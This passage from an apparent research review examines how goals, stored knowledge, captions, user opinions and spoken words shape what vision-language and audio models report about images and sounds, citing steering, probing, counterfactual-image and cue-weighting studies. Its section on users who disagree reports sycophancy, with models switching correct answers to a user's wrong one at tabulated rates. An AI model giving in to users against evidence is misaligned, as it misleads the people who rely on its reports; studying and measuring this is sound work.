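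However, a goal does not reorganise the whole representation. In another test, the researchers showed the model 36 pictures of single objects, one for each combination of colour and shape, and asked about either property. Pictures of the same shape had more similar image tokens than pictures of the same colour, whichever question came first, though the colour question narrowed the gap.

### Freezing the relevant object

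The researchers tested whether the amplification affects the answer by freezing the relevant object's tokens from a chosen layer onwards. Later layers could still read these tokens but not change them, which prevented further amplification. The researchers then measured the model's preference for the correct answer using logits, the scores from which it computes the next token's probabilities. If the relevant object is red and the other is blue, the preference is the gap between the logits for "red" and "blue".

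Freezing reduced this gap at every layer they tried, for both colour and shape, even when they froze only the final layers, where amplification was strongest. But freezing prevents every change to those tokens, not just amplification, and it gives later layers outdated vectors. The experiment therefore shows that late processing of the relevant object contributes to the model's confidence, but not that amplification is the cause.

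In a second, more specific intervention, the researchers added or subtracted the direction for a colour or shape at layers 20, 22 and 24. This changed the logit gap much more when they edited the relevant object than when they edited the other one. Strengthening an attribute in the image tokens can therefore affect the answer, and the size of the effect depends on which object the prompt makes relevant.

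### True, random and false text before the picture

In the experiments described so far, the prompt stated a goal. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) instead put information about the image before the image in the prompt and tested whether the image representation became more useful. They examined the image tokens' values in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which are the content that attention heads copy from those tokens to others. They used these values directly to perform visual tasks, without asking the model for an answer.

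The first task was to find the part of a photograph that a phrase described, with a caption placed before the image. The second was to match corresponding points on two objects of the same kind, with the object's name before the images. The third was to divide road scenes into labelled regions, with a sentence before each image giving the time of day and type of road. The controls were an irrelevant passage about croissants and tea and, for two of the tasks, a false description. Higher scores are better.

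| Task | No text | True text | Irrelevant text | False text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a described region | 64.8 | 65.3 | 64.4 | – |
| Matching points | 46.1 | 46.5 | 45.8 | 44.9 |
| Labelling city streets by day | 69.7 | 70.4 | 68.9 | 68.5 |
| Labelling highways at night | 63.4 | 68.2 | 63.2 | 62.1 |

True text improved every score, but by only 0.4 to 0.7 points in three of the four rows. Irrelevant text lowered the same three scores by 0.3 to 0.8 points, so any text might change them by about as much. The gain of 4.8 points on highways at night is much more convincing. Each score comes from the best-performing attention head and layer, so it doesn't show that the image tokens improved as a whole.

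False text did more harm than irrelevant text in all three comparisons. When the researchers described a highway at night as a city street in daytime, the score fell from 63.4 to 62.1. The effect is small, but its direction suggests that a false statement about a picture can worsen the model's representation of it. This is more like the influence of a belief than that of a goal.

### How probes and steering can mislead

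Liu and colleagues' results also show how much visual information a model can hold without using it. In one test, the model had to choose which of two pictures shared the art style of a third. The researchers answered the same questions by averaging each picture's image values and choosing the closer match. Their published figures imply that this method was right about 81% of the time, while the model was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Similarly, a goal that a probe finds in the image tokens may have no effect on the answer.

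How well a method detects a concept is also a poor predictor of how well it can change that concept. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) compares several methods for finding concepts in image tokens, then uses each to steer the model's answers. Emb-Lens, an existing method, could identify concepts but was remarkably poor at steering. A tester who tried to steer with an Emb-Lens direction and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

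Steering can also change a model's answer just by making an object unrecognisable. This may be what happened when Song and colleagues made their random vectors long enough to change answers from one to zero and from yes to no. They therefore kept all other vectors below the strength at which random vectors started to change answers. Changes from one to two, from no to yes, or from one named object to another are more convincing, because damage alone is less likely to produce them.

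Steering along a meaningful direction can still push the model into a state that no prompt would produce. Song and colleagues applied their edits across 15 consecutive layers, more than half of Qwen2.5-VL's backbone. A model might respond to a change that large even if the much smaller change caused by an ordinary prompt had no effect. A tester can measure how far ordinary prompts move the image tokens along the steering vector and keep the edit within that range. Activation patching, which copies in a value from another run of the model, avoids part of the problem because the model produced that value itself.

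*Decoder-as-a-Probe* adds a check for side effects by comparing the model's answers about unrelated concepts before and after steering, with each method set to the strength at which it changed 40% of the target answers. In the shapes experiment, an edit that changes how many red objects the model counts should not change its answers about their positions. If it does, the edit has probably damaged the representation.

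### Whether the effect is only attention

A defender of isolated perception could accept all of these results and reply that they show only the effects of attention. People also attend to what matters for their task, and attention can sharpen what they see. In *Attention and Encapsulation*, the philosopher Quilty-Dunn argues that no effect of attention violates encapsulation, even if attention operates inside perception and not just on its inputs.

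Quilty-Dunn's argument depends on the difference between a perceptual process that uses a piece of information and one that is merely affected by another process that uses it. Suppose people see things they want as closer than they are. If the system that estimates distance used the desire as an input, it would not be encapsulated. But the desire might instead make people attend to the object, which would strengthen the signal from it and make it look closer. The distance system would then calculate as usual from a stronger signal, without access to the desire.

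He distinguishes attention to places, to features and to objects. Marking the relevant object in a picture resembles attention to an object, and strengthening every object's shape resembles attention to a feature. The worked example of the square fits his account especially well because it multiplies a signal, which he and other researchers call an increase in gain. On this view, amplification alone does not show that perception in the backbone lacks encapsulation.

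Other evidence supports the comparison with human attention. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Han Zhang (2026) asked two models to point to the places they would examine in 4,887 scenes, either to find an object or to remember the scene, and compared their choices with where people had looked under similar instructions. When the object was present, Qwen3-VL-32B's search choices correlated at 0.73 with people's gaze during search but only 0.15 with their gaze during free viewing. The correlations were 0.45 and 0.19 when the object was absent, so the model was not simply pointing at the target. Attention weights inside both models showed a weaker version of the same pattern. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) gives three examples in which a second copy of a picture, placed after the question, drew more on the relevant parts of the first copy. These studies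 show that a goal changes which parts of an image a model selects or attends to, but they do not measure what the image tokens represent.

The defence is harder to apply to the mark of relevance than to the amplification. To mark the object above the green square, the model has to combine the words "above" and "green square" with the positions of objects in the picture. Some operation on the image tokens therefore uses the content of the goal. Attention heads copy content from one token to another, so they do more than strengthen or weaken signals.

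An example from Abhinandan and colleagues suggests that words from the goal end up in the image tokens. They used the logit lens, a technique that converts an internal vector into the word the model would produce from it. In a picture of a running boy, some patches decoded to "boy" and "running" when the question came after the image. When a question about whether an adult was chasing a child came before the image, the same patches decoded to "ahead" and "chase". The question seems to have added content, not just strengthened what was already there. But the logit lens is approximate, and a token might carry a word from the question alongside an unchanged representation of the boy.

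Quilty-Dunn's distinction might still apply if one set of components marks the relevant object and another computes its shape and colour. Song and colleagues observed that the mark appears several layers before the amplification, which is compatible with this, but their experiments don't show whether separate components are responsible.

*Cognitive penetration and informational encapsulation* (Clarke, 2020) offers another defence of encapsulation. If perception consists of a series of small modules, beliefs and goals could alter the signals passing between them while each module remained encapsulated. But almost any model would count as encapsulated if each layer of its backbone were treated as a module. Quilty-Dunn similarly warns that when a theory divides perception into layers that communicate only with their neighbours, each layer is technically encapsulated, but this no longer helps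 to separate perception from the rest of the mind.

For someone who relies on the model's answers, the size and direction of the effect may matter more than whether perception is encapsulated in this strict sense. Quilty-Dunn accepts that attention can badly mislead people. A frightened person's attention may amplify the snake-like features of an ambiguous object, so that they see a snake and treat what they see as a reason to be afraid. An engineer who asks a model to look for cracks could have a similar problem if the request amplifies the crack-like features of a scratch.

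Attention has limits. A person who learns that a pattern of dots shows a Dalmatian may suddenly see the dog, but will not see a fire station there, however strongly they associate the two. This suggests that a sharper test for models is whether a goal can add a property that the picture does not contain. Song and colleagues found no sign of this in the scores for absent colours and shapes. But they chose those properties at random, and none of the prompts in the amplification experiments gave the model a reason to favour them.

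A tester could ask a model for fruit ripe enough for jam, then show it a picture of a blue strawberry. The tester would compare the strawberry's score for red with its score after a neutral request of the same length. The score for purple, which the goal does not favour, would serve as a control. If the score for blue rose, attention alone could explain it. If the score for red rose and the score for purple did not, the goal would have added a colour that was not in the picture.

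## Testing whether stored knowledge changes what a model reports seeing

A tester can change a model's goal by changing the prompt, but this doesn't change the knowledge stored in the model's weights. To measure the influence of that knowledge, researchers instead alter a familiar object in a picture so that it contradicts what the model learned in training, then ask the model about it.

### Building the test

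*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of such pictures called Visual CounterFact. The researchers started with objects that have a well-known colour. Some came from a survey in which people listed the typical features of everyday things, and an object qualified if at least 30% of them named the same colour. The researchers found a photograph of each object on a white background and changed its colour to one of the five that LLaVA-Next, a model they later tested, ranked as least likely for that object. They changed only the hue, which kept the texture and shading realistic. The set shows 575 objects, each in its usual colour and in an unusual one. Another 877 pairs of pictures reverse relative size, for example by showing a fly that is bigger than a strawberry.

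The researchers asked two kinds of question about each picture, such as "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" For a blue strawberry, the right answers are "blue" and "red". A model that gives the same answer to both gets one wrong, and its answer shows whether it relied on the picture or on stored knowledge.

A wrong answer could also mean that the model didn't recognise the object or can't identify that shade of blue. A full test therefore needs several conditions.

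| Picture | Question | What the answer helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Blue strawberry | What colour is this strawberry? | Whether the usual colour displaces the visible one |
| Blue strawberry | What colour are most strawberries? | Whether the visible colour displaces the usual one |
| Red strawberry | Both | Whether the model handles the object and the questions in the ordinary case |
| None | What colour are most strawberries? | Whether the model has stored the usual colour |
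| Blue cup | What colour is this cup? | Whether the model can report this blue at all |

Most researchers include the original pictures, but a correct answer on them doesn't show whether the model used the pixels or stored knowledge, since either could lead it to answer "red" for a red strawberry. Asking the same questions without the pictures shows how often the model can answer correctly from stored knowledge alone.

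Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, included such a run in a test of which way an object faces. They replaced each picture with a caption such as "A girl carrying an umbrella" and gave Qwen3-VL-32B six directions to choose from. It answered correctly for 42.1% of the ordinary pictures and 2.7% of the altered ones, where guessing would score 16.7%. With the pictures, it scored 93.3% and 45.9%. The model therefore favours certain directions even without a picture. But every altered object faced up or down and no ordinary one did, so the model might avoid answering "up" or "down" for any object.

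### When the picture displaces the usual answer

On Visual CounterFact, stored knowledge had little effect on the models' answers about the pictured object. Golovanevsky and colleagues tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each. The table gives their accuracy in percent but omits Janus-Pro's results on questions about size.

| Model and property | "This", original | "This", altered | "Most", original | "Most", altered |
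|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next, colour | 82.1 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2-VL, colour | 85.2 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro, colour | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 43.3 |
| LLaVA-Next, size | 89.9 | 82.2 | 89.5 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, size | 98.2 | 94.0 | 96.6 | 23.2 |

When the question was about "this" object, an unusual colour lowered the models' accuracy by between 0.4 and 4.2 percentage points. Most errors on these questions were similar colours, such as gold instead of orange. When the question was about "most" objects of that kind, accuracy fell by about half or more, because the models often gave the property shown in the picture.

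The second result isn't evidence against isolated perception. The picture influenced the answer about general knowledge, and a model with perfectly isolated perception could make the same mistake. The mistake may not be a failure of memory either. People who show someone a picture and ask about strawberries usually expect the answer to take the picture into account, and the models may have interpreted the question that way. High scores on the original pictures don't show whether the models had stored the usual colour, because a red strawberry displays the answer to both questions. Asking the "most" question without a picture would test this. Indirect evidence suggests that they had stored it, since the usual answer often became more probable in LLaVA-Next's later layers before the visible one overtook it.

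### When the usual answer displaces the picture

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, found the opposite error. They changed one detail in pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count the legs or stripes. They tested five of the leading models at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures correctly, but their average accuracy on the altered ones was far lower.

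| Subject | Alteration | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1 |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3 |
| Logos | A stripe, circle or similar element changed | 6.1 |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3 |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4 |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3 |

The published average of 17.05% also includes a set of optical illusions with yes-or-no questions, half of them unaltered. Without that set, the average is about 11%. Across all seven subjects, 75.7% of answers matched the usual answer. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the questions were hard for people too.

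Newer models still make this error. Vo and colleagues found similar results for GPT-5 and Grok-4. Wang and colleagues repeated the leg-counting test on ten open models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 from 2026. They used Google's Gemini to redraw the animals with one to five legs, and kept a picture only if two people independently counted the intended number. On the altered animals, Qwen3-VL-32B was right 4.2% of the time and Gemma-4-31B 21.3%. On the whole set, which also included normal animals, seven of the ten models scored exactly 30.0%. Those seven came from five model families, and their identical scores suggest they all gave much the same answers, presumably the usual leg counts.

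Stored knowledge can't explain every error of this kind. Vo and colleagues invented the patterned grids, so no model could have learned from its training data what they should contain. Even so, 43% of the answers about the odd cell gave the number suggested by the surrounding cells. The expectation came from the rest of the picture, and Pylyshyn would not have counted that influence as cognitive penetration. So if a model overlooks a missing window in a row of windows, a tester can't assume that the model's knowledge of buildings is responsible.

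### What decides the direction of the error

The two datasets test different things, although their results seem to contradict each other. Wang and colleagues provide the closest comparison, because they asked the same model about the colour and the legs of animals edited with the same tool. Without any examples in the prompt, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the right colour for 70.0% of the miscoloured animals, but the right number of legs for 4.2% of those with an unusual number. Colour covers most of the animal, and earlier probes could read it almost perfectly from the image tokens before those tokens entered the backbone. To count legs, a model has to find each one and keep it separate from the others. The same model counted up to eight plain circles with 93.8% accuracy, so difficulty with small numbers doesn't explain the errors. It seems more likely that stored knowledge overrides visual evidence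 when that evidence is hard to extract from the picture.

The size of the alteration probably matters too. Visual CounterFact recolours a whole object, and in its size pairs one object is about three times as wide as the other. Vo and colleagues changed only a single leg or stripe. The models they tested did better on altered shoe logos (17.6%) than on altered car logos (0.4%), which often take up less of the photograph. But the logos also differ in design, and enlarging the whole image from 384 to 1,152 pixels made little difference. Establishing the effect of size would require enlarging the same alteration in steps while keeping everything else fixed.

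The images also differ in background, which is white in Visual CounterFact but a realistic scene in the photographs of altered animals and logos. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, average accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. That share fell about twice as much as accuracy rose, so many of the new answers were still wrong. The backgrounds had made the models more likely to give the usual answer, but removing them also revealed that the models counted poorly.

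Wording has a large effect when it changes which question the model is answering, as switching from "this" to "most" does, but much less when it only urges the model to look harder. Telling the models to rely only on details in the image barely improved their counts. Asking "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" about a five-legged animal didn't help much either, since the models answered such questions about altered pictures correctly only 25.1% of the time.

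A test that altered only colours could therefore suggest that stored knowledge barely influences a model, while a test that altered only legs could suggest that the model hardly uses the picture. Testers should choose alterations like those the model will meet in use. If an engineer will use the model to inspect damaged parts, a missing bolt is a better test than a part painted the wrong colour.

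### Illusions that are not there

People still see the Müller-Lyer illusion when they know the lines are equal. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) tested whether knowledge of the illusion instead changes what models report seeing. He drew the figure with lines that plainly differed in length and asked which was longer. He made similar changes to nine other well-known figures, for example replacing the duck-rabbit drawing with an ordinary duck.

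GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini treated most of the altered figures as illusions. When the prompt began with "In the following visual illusion", they did so for nearly all of them. They also reported illusions in some of the simple pictures that Ullman included as controls. Unlike in people, what these models had learned about the famous figure outweighed an obvious difference in the picture. Ullman used only one altered version of each figure, which is enough to show that the error exists but not how common it is. Vo and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger set of six illusions. Their five models were right only 23.7% of the time on the altered versions, although the questions had two possible answers.

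Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 300 new drawings based on 25 illusions. Some drawings reversed the features that cause the illusion, such as the fins on the Müller-Lyer lines, and others left them out. When asked which line was "actually" longer, or an equivalent question for the other figures, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. Illusory answers returned when the question was how the picture "looks", and they made up 87 to 89% of Sonnet's answers even when the prompt had just stated the truth. Sonnet's Müller-Lyer answers also reversed when Watanabe reversed the fins, so a habit of always choosing the top line can't explain those answers.

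This looks much more like the human pattern. But the models may also have learned from text how people describe such figures, and Watanabe concludes that the data cannot distinguish these explanations. For several figures, learned descriptions seem the better explanation. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Turning the notches outwards should remove the triangle, but the models still reported a triangle in 90 to 100% of their answers. They also reported movement in altered versions of motion illusions, although people see movement only in the originals.

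These results don't show whether Sonnet 5.5 would pass Ullman's version of the Müller-Lyer test. The earlier models failed on drawings that had both the familiar fins and lines of different lengths. Watanabe tested Sonnet on lines that differed in length by 10%, and it identified the difference in at least 99% of cases, but those drawings had no fins.

### Giving the model worked examples

A model that says a five-legged puma has four legs might be unable to count the legs, or able to count them but give the usual number anyway. Wang and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by putting examples in the prompt before the test picture, each with a picture, a question and the correct answer. The examples covered the possible answers about equally, so a model couldn't gain by favouring the most frequent one. The five tasks were counting legs, naming an animal's colour, naming the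 shape of a road sign, saying which way an object faces and describing how two objects are arranged.

With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-235B improved by 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version improved by 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 points on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the models how to format an answer, scores on both kinds of picture should have improved. The smaller room for improvement on ordinary pictures doesn't explain the whole difference, because in the 32-billion version's colour task, accuracy on ordinary animals fell from 91.7% to 87.9% while accuracy on miscoloured ones rose from 70.0% to 96.7%. The exact size of that 26.7-point rise is uncertain, because a chart in the same paper shows it as only 15.3 points.

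The content of the examples mattered. When the researchers replaced the example pictures with blank ones, accuracy on leg counting, colour and sign shape fell below what it was with no examples. But examples couldn't supply an ability the model lacked. They didn't reliably improve its counting of 8 to 16 simple shapes, where there was no usual answer to overcome. Vo and colleagues had reported that examples didn't help at all. Wang and colleagues attribute that result to too few examples, with too little variety in their answers.

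The improvement shows that the models could often get the right answer from the picture, but it doesn't show where the original error occurred. The examples came before the test picture, so they could have changed how the models represented the five-legged puma, or only how they used that representation when answering.

### Masking the misleading image tokens

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to separating representation from report. They removed the examples and looked for image tokens associated with the familiar object, such as those whose vectors best matched the word "peacock" in a picture of a three-legged peacock. They then masked those tokens so that the model couldn't draw on them while writing its answer. The model had already finished processing the picture, so the image tokens were identical with and without the mask. As a control, they masked an equal number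 of tokens chosen at random from those that matched neither the familiar object nor the evidence for the right answer. The table gives percent accuracy on ordinary and altered pictures combined.

| Model and task | No mask | Random tokens masked | Misleading tokens masked | 16 examples, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, legs | 32.1 | 28.2 | 46.3 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, colour | 80.3 | 83.8 | 95.3 | 92.2 |
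| Qwen3-VL-32B, sign shape | 86.4 | 79.2 | 92.6 | 94.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B, legs | 40.9 | 36.5 | 58.8 | 73.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B, colour | 82.5 | 82.5 | 91.7 | 92.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B, sign shape | 92.6 | 92.1 | 95.8 | 99.1 |

Masking the misleading tokens improved every score. Because the image tokens hadn't changed, the errors that masking corrected must have arisen when the model used those tokens to produce an answer. Such errors make up about three-quarters of Qwen3-VL's errors on colour but only about a fifth on legs. The random mask rules out a general benefit from having fewer tokens, but it matched only the number of misleading tokens, not their position, so it may have covered mostly background. A stricter control would mask other tokens on the animal's body.

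The remaining errors could have several causes. The model may have miscounted, or stored knowledge may have changed the image tokens before the mask took effect. Knowledge could also have reached the answer through the words of the question, a route the mask left open, because those words had already drawn on the "peacock" tokens before the answer began.

A model would call the blue strawberry "red" whether it lost the color in its encoder, lost it in the backbone or ignored it when answering, so the answers alone can't distinguish these causes. Checking the encoder can rule out the first. Linear probes that Vo and colleagues trained on the output of vision encoders reached 95.3% accuracy on leg counting, so the encoders had recorded the information that the models' answers left out. The mask shows that some errors arise when the model forms its answer. Neither check can show whether stored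 knowledge changed the image tokens in the backbone, because the mask keeps them in whatever state the backbone left them. Finding that out still requires comparing the blue strawberry with the blue cup layer by layer.

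## Measuring how text is weighed against image and sound

A belief that competes with the picture can also come from the prompt, as a caption, a transcript or a user's opinion. Testers can control this kind of belief directly by making a caption vague or exact, true or false, and measuring how closely the answer follows it. But a model may be right to rely more on a caption than on a blurred photograph, so a test needs a standard for how much weight the text should get.

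### The ideal observer's rule

Psychologists have such a standard for the human senses. In a cue-conflict experiment, they give a person two cues to the same quantity, make the cues disagree slightly, and measure how close the person's answer is to each. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes an experiment on vision and touch in which people relied more on touch once the experimenters added noise to the visual cue.

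Psychologists compare the answers with those of an ideal observer, a hypothetical reasoner that combines the cues with the smallest possible error. It gives each cue a weight equal to the cue's inverse variance divided by the sum of the inverse variances. For an image and a text,

w(image) = (1/σ²(image)) / (1/σ²(image) + 1/σ²(text)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors made with that cue alone.

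Suppose a model estimates the length of a crack from a photograph with an error whose standard deviation is 2 mm, and the lengths recorded in an engineer's maintenance notes have an error whose standard deviation is 4 mm. The inverse variances are 1/4 and 1/16, so the photograph gets a weight of 0.25/0.3125 = 0.8 and the note gets 0.2. If the estimate from the photograph is 30 mm and the length in the note is 40 mm, the best estimate is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 32 mm.

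With a weight of *w* on the photograph, the variance of the combined estimate is 4*w*² + 16(1 − *w*)². This is lowest at *w* = 0.8, where the standard deviation is about 1.8 mm, lower than with either cue alone. Equal weights would give about 2.2 mm, which is worse than using only the photograph.

The rule assumes that both cues describe the same crack, neither is systematically too high or too low, and their errors are independent. If the note is about a different part, it should get no weight, however precise it is. Xie and Alanwar report that the brain also allows for this, by estimating how likely two signals are to have the same source.

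### A marker on a ruler

Xie and Alanwar applied the method to six open vision-language models. Each picture showed a red marker on a line numbered from 0 to 1, and a sentence also gave the marker's position. The researchers made each cue less reliable in six steps. They blurred the marker and added noise to the picture, and they widened the position given in the sentence from "exactly" one value to a range half as long as the line. They first tested each cue alone to measure each model's errors, then tested all 36 combinations, with the positions given by the two cues differing by up to 0.10.

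For each combination, they calculated how much weight the model gave the picture and how much an ideal observer would have given it. They then fitted a line through the 36 pairs of weights. A slope of 1 means the model's weights change as much as the ideal weights when reliability changes, and a slope of 0 means the model's weights don't change.

The slopes depend on how the ideal observer interprets a sentence such as "between 0.4 and 0.6". One version of the observer treats it as a bell curve centred on 0.5. The other treats every position in the range as equally likely and rules out the rest, which is closer to what the sentence means. If a clear picture shows the marker at 0.55, the second observer answers 0.55, while the first shifts its answer towards 0.5.

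| Model | Slope, bell curve | Slope, equal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

All six models gave the picture more weight when they should have, but by the stricter standard their weights changed only 11 to 82% as much as the ideal weights did. The models also tended to give the sentence too much weight. Their average weight on the picture ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal values ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. However, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the picture too much weight, 0.70, when the picture was clear and the sentence stated the exact answer.

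These weights are averages, so they don't show how the models reached individual answers. Between 39 and 78% of answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence, which is the best guess without the picture. The sentence gave an exact value in only a sixth of the combinations, so those cases can't account for all of this copying. A model with a weight of 0.3 on the picture often copied the sentence on most trials and read the picture on the rest.

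Switching between cues is much less accurate than blending them. In the crack example, a model that used the photograph 80% of the time and the note 20% of the time would have an average squared error of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 6.4, or a typical error of about 2.5 mm, compared with 1.8 mm for blending. The average weights are the same in both cases, so a tester needs to look at individual answers as well as the fitted weight.

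Removing the numbered line made the picture much harder to use, and five models then almost ignored it, giving it an average weight of 0 to 0.07 when the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20. The results may also depend on the choice of models, since four of the six share a Qwen language backbone and the other two read the ruler worst. But Xie and Alanwar cite an earlier test by Ma and colleagues in which many, though not all, of the nine models also relied less on a picture once it was blurred.

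### Captions that contradict the picture

A model can't blend "dog" and "cat" as it can blend two lengths, so when a caption contradicts an image, researchers count how often the model's answer follows each one. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on four visual tasks and concluded that the models had "blind faith in text" when the text contradicted the image.

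*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) found that the preference for image or text varies by model. The researchers paired pictures with false captions and asked four 7-billion-parameter models either what was in the picture or what the caption said. The answer options included both the pictured object and the one in the caption. For almost every model and dataset, accuracy was lower than when the model received only the picture or only the caption, and most wrong answers named the object from the other source. But InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked about the caption than when asked about the picture, because they tended to name the pictured object.

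Qwen2.5-VL's preference between image and caption depended on the pictures. When asked about the image, it was right for 91.7% of Pascal VOC photographs but only 34.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Unreliable vision might partly justify relying on the caption for CIFAR-10, because those pictures are only 32 pixels wide and a caption is normally good evidence of what a picture shows. But a model asked what the caption says should give the picture no weight, because the caption's words are in the prompt.

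Hua and colleagues also examined the models' internal vectors. After the early layers, linear probes could identify both the pictured object and the one in the caption, regardless of which one the question asked about. Other probes could detect whether the two matched, with nearly 100% accuracy in the final layers. The models had therefore kept the information they needed to answer correctly.

In the sample prompts for Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision, the picture came before the caption. Under a causal mask, the caption can't have changed the image tokens, so its influence must have arisen later, as the model formed its answer. An intervention on Qwen2.5-VL supports this explanation. The researchers multiplied the output of single attention heads by ten only at the last position in the prompt, which left the image tokens unchanged. Amplifying one head raised accuracy on CIFAR-10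 pictures from 34.5% to 47.5% but reduced accuracy on Pascal VOC captions from 86.0% to 55.0%. That head shifted answers towards the picture regardless of the question. Another head helped with whichever source the question asked about, but it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures less, to 44.5%.

### Users who disagree

A user's opinion differs from a caption because the user may be trying to correct the model. Giving in to a user against the evidence is usually called sycophancy. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested for it with questions about clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs of people. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly, then asked them again with a wrong answer from the user. The user stated the answer flatly, offered it as a belief, expressed strong confidence, claimed authority or said that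 others agreed. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model switched to the user's answer. In the last column, the user objected after the model had answered.

| Model | Flat statement | Claimed authority | Average of all five | Average, after an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 78.9 | 51.0 | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4 | 52.3 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 30.8 | 17.5 | 17.0 | 23.6 |
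| Mistral Small 4 | 66.8 | 65.4 | 59.6 | 54.5 |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 52.7 | 39.3 | 36.9 | 10.8 |

An ideal observer should give more weight to an expert than to someone who offers no credentials, but all five models followed the user's claim more often when it was stated flatly, without credentials. This suggests they weren't weighting the claim by the user's reliability. They may instead have treated it as a given fact of the problem.

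The models' willingness to give in on pathology images is easier to defend. GPT-5.4-Mini answered 83 of the 150 yes-or-no pathology questions correctly without pressure, when guessing would have given about 75. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, it knew only about 16 of those 83. When two independent sources disagree on a yes-or-no question and neither answer is more likely beforehand, it is best to follow the source that is right more often. A model that barely beats chance should therefore usually defer to a competent pathologist. But the user in this test was always wrong, so the results can't show whether a model defers sensibly.

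Islam and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning models wrote before answering affected their answers. They replaced the reasoning written under pressure with the model's earlier, correct reasoning, and left the picture and the user's claim in place. This corrected 79.2% of the wrong answers about mathematical figures but only 31.4% of those about pathology images. The models seem to have followed the reasoning in mathematics, but on pathology images the user's claim often prevailed even when the model had a correct account of the picture.

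*Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model abandons a correct answer for a user's wrong opinion, and a wrong answer for a user's correct opinion. It then tests three ways of making Qwen2-VL-7B less sycophantic.

| Version of the model | Accepts a correct opinion (%) | Accepts a wrong opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.4 | 13.0 |
| Trained to resist wrong opinions | 6.2 | 0.6 |
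| Trained to describe the picture and assess the opinion first | 28.9 | 3.5 |
| Given a prompt to do the same, without training | 60.0 | 35.1 |

Training the model only to resist users made it almost impossible to correct. This version would have scored best on a test in which the user was always wrong, although it had mostly learned to ignore users. The version that first described the picture kept most of the original's tendency to accept correction and made about a quarter as many sycophantic errors.

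Pi and colleagues also found that models gave in less often when a written description containing the answer replaced the picture. GPT-4o changed 12.4% of its answers with pictures and 7.5% with descriptions. Part of that gap may be sensible, since a description that states the answer is stronger evidence than a picture the model might misread. Reducing the picture's resolution also made models change their answers more often, as the ideal observer's rule would predict, but the effect was small. For InternVL2-8B, the rate rose from 19.5% to 22.2% when the resolution fell to a sixteenth.

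Models also give in to disagreement when asked a moral question about an image. Rabby (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, found that when a user disagreed without offering new evidence, models changed right judgements to wrong ones substantially more often than the reverse. These changes could reflect a change in values rather than in what the model reports seeing.

### Words against the voice

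In speech, the competing text is the words being spoken. The voice also conveys the speaker's age, emotion and identity, but models often answer questions about these from the words. Xie and Alanwar describe VoxParadox, a set of 2,000 synthetic clips in which the voice and the words conflict. In one, a young adult's voice says "I am an elderly adult". Twelve models gave answers that matched the voice only 6 to 31% of the time and the words 64% of the time.

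Low scores could mean the models can't hear the difference. *One Waveform, Two Stories* (2026) checks for this by testing five models on sounds without speech, then adding a spoken claim about those sounds. Without speech, Step-Audio-2-mini identified the order of sounds correctly 72.6% of the time, so it could often hear the order. Its accuracy rose to 96.8% when the speaker described the order correctly and fell to 7.5% when the speaker got it wrong.

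Another control adds words that carry no useful information, so an ideal observer would be equally accurate with or without them. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) tested how well models identify a speaker's emotion from the voice alone and then with a transcript of emotionally neutral words. Several models, including Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, often did worse with the transcript, perhaps because they treated neutral words as evidence of a neutral mood.

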